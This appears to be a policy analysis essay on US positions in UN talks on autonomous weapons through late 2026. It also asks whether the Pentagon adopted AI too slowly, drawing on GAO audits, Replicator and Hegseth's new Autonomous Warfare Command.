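Clarifying humanitarian law could not have satisfied Human Rights Watch, because the organization wants to change what the law requires. An autonomous weapon that reliably distinguished enemy soldiers from civilians could be lawful even after present law was clarified, but Human Rights Watch would still ban it for targeting people. The Red Cross also believes that humanitarian law does not sufficiently address the specific risks of these weapons, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). The Biden administration could reasonably disagree with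 both organizations, but it needed to defend that disagreement on its merits rather than call for more preparatory work.

The experts then spent years preparing. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), their new mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", preferably before the end of 2025. In September 2025 SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, found some common ground among states and said further progress required political will and leadership. A year later, Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the experts' final text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, even though it fell short of the progress they had made. By then the "clarify first" argument had become a postponement, and a later government could repeat it indefinitely because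 the State Department had never specified how much clarity would be enough.

### What changed under Trump

The Biden administration did not rule out that clarification would lead to a treaty, though it never promised to support one. It voted for the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, in December 2023, and for a second a year later. The first asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and in its submission the administration welcomed the resolution as recognition of the work in Geneva. Neither resolution opened treaty negotiations, so voting for them did not require the administration to change its position. In late 2025, under Trump, the United States voted against a third resolution, alongside Russia, Israel and North Korea.

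The Geneva text of September 2026 breaks more sharply with Biden-era policy. According to a Washington Post investigation described in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), US and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours on the last day revising the text behind closed doors. They removed requirements that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner and that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack. Human Rights Watch reported that references to explainability and traceability were also removed. Reliability and traceability are two of the Pentagon's AI Ethical Principles, and the Biden administration had spent 2023 asking other countries to adopt much the same standards. The text still treats human control and judgment as necessary for compliance with the law.

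On 4 November 2026 the Trump administration proposed that the experts work for five more years towards a non-binding instrument. According to Edwards, it argued that states can adopt and update voluntary rules faster as technology changes, and that such rules avoid creating a separate legal regime for the countries that ratify a treaty. It also argued that nobody has established that autonomous weapons are inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians. Much of this repeats what the Biden administration had argued, but ruling out a binding result in advance was new. In 2023 the State Department had described clarification as work that a treaty would need.

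The CCW's Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Its chair proposed two years of negotiations on a binding protocol. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. This was a large majority of the Convention's 128 parties, but it was not enough under the consensus rule.

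Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes in detail how the text was weakened. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that favors a treaty, and blames both countries. Supporters of a treaty first gave up the word "protocol" and then any commitment that the instrument would be binding. At about two on Saturday morning, they were proposing only to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the text no longer mentioned prohibitions, and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

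The experts now have until 2028 to draft an instrument whose legal force is undecided, and they must again agree by consensus. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass was either half full or half empty. The agreement is closer to what the United States had asked for than to what the majority wanted, although the United States got two years instead of five and no promise that the result would be voluntary.

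In Løvold's account, the last refusals came from Russia. This suggests that American support for negotiations in the earlier period would not by itself have produced a treaty in Geneva, though it would have left Russia more isolated.

### A treaty without the main military powers

Løvold concludes that states which want legal rules must now pursue them outside the CCW. Governments have already negotiated bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions at separate conferences, and a treaty banning nuclear weapons at the UN General Assembly. No single state could veto the text in any of these negotiations. According to the Future of Life Institute, a process outside the CCW could also include the 66 UN members that do not belong to it.

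The Biden administration warned against this route in its 2024 submission, arguing that efforts without all interested states could lead to fragmentation and divergent rules. That risk is real, but US resistance was helping to push other governments toward this route.

A treaty of this kind would bind few of the countries most likely to build advanced autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia and China never joined the ban on anti-personnel mines, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because of the threat from Russia. States that feel threatened may also stay out of or leave a ban on autonomous weapons, particularly if their enemy has not accepted it.

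A treaty could still have some effect on countries that did not join it. Belgium, a NATO member, was among the seven states that proposed negotiations before the November conference. If Belgium and other allies joined a treaty, American commanders might have to keep certain weapons out of joint operations or away from allied bases. A treaty would also give all governments a written standard for judging an attack, which the Declaration's "appropriate care" does not provide.

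A treaty without the main powers would therefore probably do little more than the Declaration has to reduce the danger from Russian or Chinese weapons, though it would do more to restrain the countries that joined. The Biden administration could have tried for something better than either by supporting negotiations in Geneva on its own draft articles while keeping its veto and its right not to ratify. Russia might have blocked the attempt, but the United States would have risked little by trying.

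## Was the Pentagon adopting AI too slowly?

Technologists complained that the Pentagon was adopting AI too slowly, the opposite of the campaigners' complaint, and they were right on the main point. Under Austin, the Pentagon adopted AI more slowly than its advisers had urged and missed its own best-known deadline. Most of the evidence points to budgeting, buying, data and hiring as the causes, and little of it to ethics rules.

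### The 2025 target

In March 2021, the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) proposed that the Defense Department be "AI-ready" by 2025. *AI and Warfare*, a chapter of the commission's final report, defines this as a force with basic digital literacy and with the infrastructure and software to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations. The target did not require any particular number of AI weapons. The commission wrote that the department was trying to make the change "without urgency".

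Its chair, Eric Schmidt, had told the Senate much the same on 23 February. He said that at its current pace of adopting technology, the military would not be able to fight in 2030 or 2035 as it planned to. He argued that the department was good at inventing things but struggled to put them to use. He wanted its annual spending on AI research to rise from around $1.5 billion to at least $8 billion by 2025, and he advised it to buy more commercially available technology. That advice suited the technology industry, where he had worked for more than 30 years.

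### Chaillan's resignation

The best-known complaint came from Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's first chief software officer, who announced his resignation on 2 September 2021. In October he told the Financial Times that the United States had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years" and that it was "already over in my opinion". The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon not conceding AI and cyber dominance to China* quoted these remarks.

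He soon said he had been misquoted. According to Overt Defense's *Former Air Force Chief Software Officer* (2021), he wrote on LinkedIn that he "never said we lost", only that the country would have no chance of winning in 15 years if it did not wake up. He still maintained that China already led in AI and cyber. The commission's chair and vice chair, Schmidt and Work, had been more careful in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, calling China a peer in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications.

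The department's spokesman, John Kirby, responded that Chaillan was "entitled to his views" and that the department was still advancing AI "in a responsible way", but did not address his claims. The Army's chief information officer, Raj Iyer, responded to the claims in Breaking Defense's *‘Absolutely Not True’* (2021), saying that the United States had the best AI technology if one counted the department, the intelligence agencies, the rest of the government and their industrial partners together. But Chaillan's complaint was that the military failed to use industry's technology, so counting that technology did not answer it. The Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, asked Chaillan for advice, and Chaillan told The Washington Times (2021) that he had agreed to be an unpaid consultant.

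Chaillan also had a commercial interest in the subject. Verdict noted in 2021 that he was listed as the founder of Prevent Breach, a cybersecurity firm that sold to federal agencies. He later founded Ask Sage, an AI platform that thousands of Defense Department teams use, according to Fortune (2026). Washington Technology's *BigBear pushes into agentic AI arena with $250M acquisition* (2025) reported that the contractor BigBear.ai had agreed to buy Ask Sage for $250 million. Chaillan stood to gain if the department bought more software, but auditors with no such interest agreed with much of what he said about its internal failings.

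### More than 600 projects, mostly research

As his main evidence of progress, Austin said in July 2021 that the Pentagon had more than 600 AI projects, "significantly more than just a year ago", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. According to Federal News Network, he also cited nearly $1.5 billion over five years for the Joint AI Center, or about $300 million a year, and a request for $112 billion in research and development funds for fiscal 2022, the department's largest ever. That request covered military research of every kind, with about a quarter for emerging technologies.

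The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that officials could not say how much they were spending on the 685 projects in the department's first AI inventory, from April 2021. About 88 percent of the projects came from research and development budget documents, and only 17 of 88 major weapon systems had an AI project clearly attached. The inventory left out classified work and anything paid for from operating budgets, so it may have understated how much AI was in use. Even so, Austin's figure was mainly a measure of research. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the summary of that February report, concluded that most AI for warfighting was still in development.

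GAO's second *Artificial Intelligence* report of 2022, published in March, found that the department's nine AI strategies and plans did not fully describe the resources they needed or the risks, and that the department had not clearly settled which office was responsible for what. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found no department-wide guidance on how to buy AI, and no timeline for writing any. In late 2021 the department had tried to speed things up by merging several offices, including the Joint AI Center, under a new Chief Digital and AI Officer. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the merger had paused work on the buying guidance.

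The department agreed with all eleven recommendations in those two reports. GAO has since closed six of the seven from March 2022, but the department had not completed any of the four on guidance for buying AI when Austin left office in January 2025. It was also late in measuring its progress. The commission had wanted performance goals for AI readiness by the end of 2021. In its AI strategy of November 2023, the department was still promising to establish indicators, and guidance on how to measure them followed in 2024.

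The Pentagon had built some of the foundations by then. In 2021 it began sending small teams of data and AI experts to the combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations, much as Schmidt had recommended that February. By the end of 2022 it had also signed cloud computing contracts with four large companies. But it still had no guidance on buying AI, so it did not meet the commission's standard of being ready for AI everywhere.

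### Ethics rules or bureaucracy?

Critics often merged two explanations for the delay. One was that ethical rules and reviews held the military back while China pressed ahead. The other was that the department was bad at budgeting, buying, handling data and hiring, and would have been slow even without ethics rules.

Chaillan blamed the American debate over the ethics of AI and Google's reluctance to work with the Pentagon, but the failings he described from experience were in the department's own management. In his resignation letter, quoted in The War Zone's *Ex-Air Force Tech Boss Eviscerates Pentagon For Already Losing The AI Race*, he complained that the department put majors and lieutenant colonels with no experience in the field in charge of cloud systems for millions of users. He said he had ended up "fixing basic cloud things and laptops".

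The Google example is weak evidence. In 2018, after protests by its employees, the company withdrew from Project Maven, which uses AI to find objects in drone video. The department found other vendors, and GAO counted Maven's products among the few AI tools for warfighting that were in operation by 2022. Google has since worked with the department on other projects, including one on cancer diagnosis. The protests came two years before the department adopted its AI Ethical Principles, so those principles did not drive the company away.

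Some better evidence supports the ethics explanation. GAO, citing the commission, reported that AI does not fit the department's existing testing methods or ethical standards, and that this can make people hesitate to use it. Officials at the Joint AI Center and the Defense Digital Service also warned against rushing out early versions of combat AI the way software companies release ordinary products, and such caution takes time. But senior review probably explains little of the slowness that the commission criticized in 2021, since, according to the department, no weapon had needed it as of 2019.

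The evidence for the second explanation is much fuller. From interviews across the department and industry, GAO identified these obstacles, among others:

- a step-by-step buying process designed for hardware, which takes too long for fast-changing software;
- no shared computing infrastructure, so each service built its own tools and kept its own data;
- a shortage of people able to build, buy or use AI;
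- large stores of raw data that nobody had labeled, and that developers could not use to train a system;
- older aircraft and ships without the space or electrical power for the necessary computers.

The Air Force faced two problems in putting AI on its U-2 spy plane, neither of them related to ethics. In 35 days, a small laboratory developed Artuu, an AI that took over the search for enemy launchers aboard a U-2 during a simulated strike in December 2020. Officials said it would need much more training before use in a real operation. When the laboratory wanted to install an AI capability on the aircraft, the program office replied that there was no processing space. The laboratory's staff looked for themselves and found one obsolete computing area they could use.

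Schmidt and his vice chair, Robert Work, called the shortage of talent the "single greatest inhibitor" of AI in national security. MeriTalk later reported a GAO finding that the department had not fully defined its AI workforce, so it could not identify which positions required AI skills.

Kathleen Hicks, Austin's deputy, has also come to stress the second explanation. In *Move Fast and Scale*, Hicks and Sherman (2026) write that the department identified more than 40 barriers to innovation and worked on problems including slow security clearances and poorly trained buyers. They put much of the blame on Congress. Since 2011 the department had spent nearly five years in total under continuing resolutions, stopgap laws that largely freeze spending at the previous year's level. Hicks is defending her own record, and Senate appropriators took a different view in July 2023, when they wrote that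 the department had not fully used its existing powers to move money during the year.

Hicks also argued that safeguards speed up adoption, because commanders will not use a system they do not trust. In an October 2024 speech, she said that AI is useful only where it is "both trusted and trustworthy", and that the department had to be both rapid and responsible (Olay, 2024, *Deputy Defense Secretary highlights DOD's commitment to responsible AI use*). Schmidt had likewise warned the Senate in 2021 that rushing would be counterproductive if troops lost confidence in AI.

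GAO's interviews partly support this. Navy officials said that AI brings limited benefit if operators do not trust it or must still do all its work by hand, and testers said they struggled to understand why advanced systems made their decisions. Good testing addresses that problem directly. A principle against unintended bias, or a review by three senior officials, may do less to help a sailor trust a targeting system. Hicks said the department's policies had made its AI "more resilient and effective than ever", but Olay's report of the speech includes no figures to back up her claim.

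### Replicator

Replicator was the department's attempt to show that it could move fast. Hicks consulted Austin before she announced it in August 2023, and he fully supported it. She promised to field "multiple thousands" of systems in several domains, such as air and sea, by August 2025. The systems were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them. Hicks wanted them to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops.

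Replicator had no separate budget at first. The services would buy the systems, while the Defense Innovation Unit, the department's link to commercial technology companies, cleared obstacles. Identifying military needs and choosing equipment to meet them can take one to two years, because each office waits for the previous one to finish. The Replicator teams ran these steps in parallel and aimed to finish a first round in about three months. Funding was slower. The department asked Congress to let it move $300 million within the 2023 budget, obtained $200 million for 2024 and requested $500 million for 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026).

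Several current and former officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that the department had delivered hundreds of systems by the deadline. The exact number is classified (The Washington Times, 2025). Officials also told MeriTalk that thousands more were on contract, and the initiative's former director declared "mission accomplished" (Maher, 2025). But the goal was to field thousands of systems, and those still on contract had not been delivered. By some estimates, Ukraine was using as many as 10,000 cheap drones a month.

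Austin and Hicks had been out of office for the last seven months of that period. In June 2025 Austin's successor, Hegseth, testified that the program had made "enormous strides", Responsible Statecraft reported. Replicator's supporters argue that its main achievement was to change how the department buys new technology. They have a point, since the department delivered hundreds of systems in two years, which is how long its planning and budgeting cycle normally takes. That still fell far short of what Hicks had promised. In October 2023 the analyst Bill Greenwalt had told a House committee that the Pentagon's acquisition system was "simply not capable" of meeting the timetable except in very limited circumstances. His assessment, which was based on problems with procurement rather than ethics, was largely right.

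People who want firmer limits worry that Replicator's speed would strain oversight. The Congressional Research Service raised this issue with lawmakers, asking whether Congress knew enough about the initiative to supervise it, since some members had found information hard to get, and whether the Defense Department would carry it out in line with its ethical principles and Directive 3000.09.

Hicks and Sherman's account gives some grounds for concern. They kept the plan within a small group before the launch so that nobody could water it down and, because of China, decided never to make some details public. They also list Michael Horowitz among the "key autonomy evangelists" who helped shape it. His office handled requests for senior review, so he was both promoting autonomous systems and helping to run the process for checking them. In the department's defense, officials later gave congressional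 members and staff dozens of briefings, and Horowitz's knowledge of the directive may have helped the planners comply with it. The public record does not show which Replicator systems, if any, needed senior review. Most of those the department has named are drones, and at least one, the Switchblade 600, is a weapon that circles before diving onto its target. Whether it needed review depends on who or what selects the target.

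### Hegseth's new command

On 30 September 2026, thirteen months after Replicator's deadline, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that it is to have "service-like authorities" and a four-star commander, and to both buy and use equipment. An interim team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare for the command.

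The announcement supports the critics who thought the earlier pace too slow. Replicator had left drone programs scattered among the services, and Hegseth evidently did not think quarterly meetings of senior officials would be enough to bring them together. The announcement also fits the second explanation for the delay better than the first, because his main remedies address problems of procurement and staffing. They move money and decisions closer to front-line units and create careers for specialists in autonomy.

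Hegseth's announcement does not show that Austin could have moved much faster. Hegseth had been in office for about twenty months when he made it, and his department was still struggling with what Vincent called "severe technical and structural bottlenecks". It also does not rule out the ethics rules as a cause of delay, because Directive 3000.09 was still in force. The command does not yet exist. Vincent reported that a memo of 30 November gives the department until 7 January 2027 to send Trump its choice of commander. The head of the Defense Innovation Unit, which ran Replicator day to day, has taken leave to lead Project Agincourt. The 2021 merger of the department's AI offices was also meant to speed up adoption, but it delayed the buying guidance that the services were waiting for.
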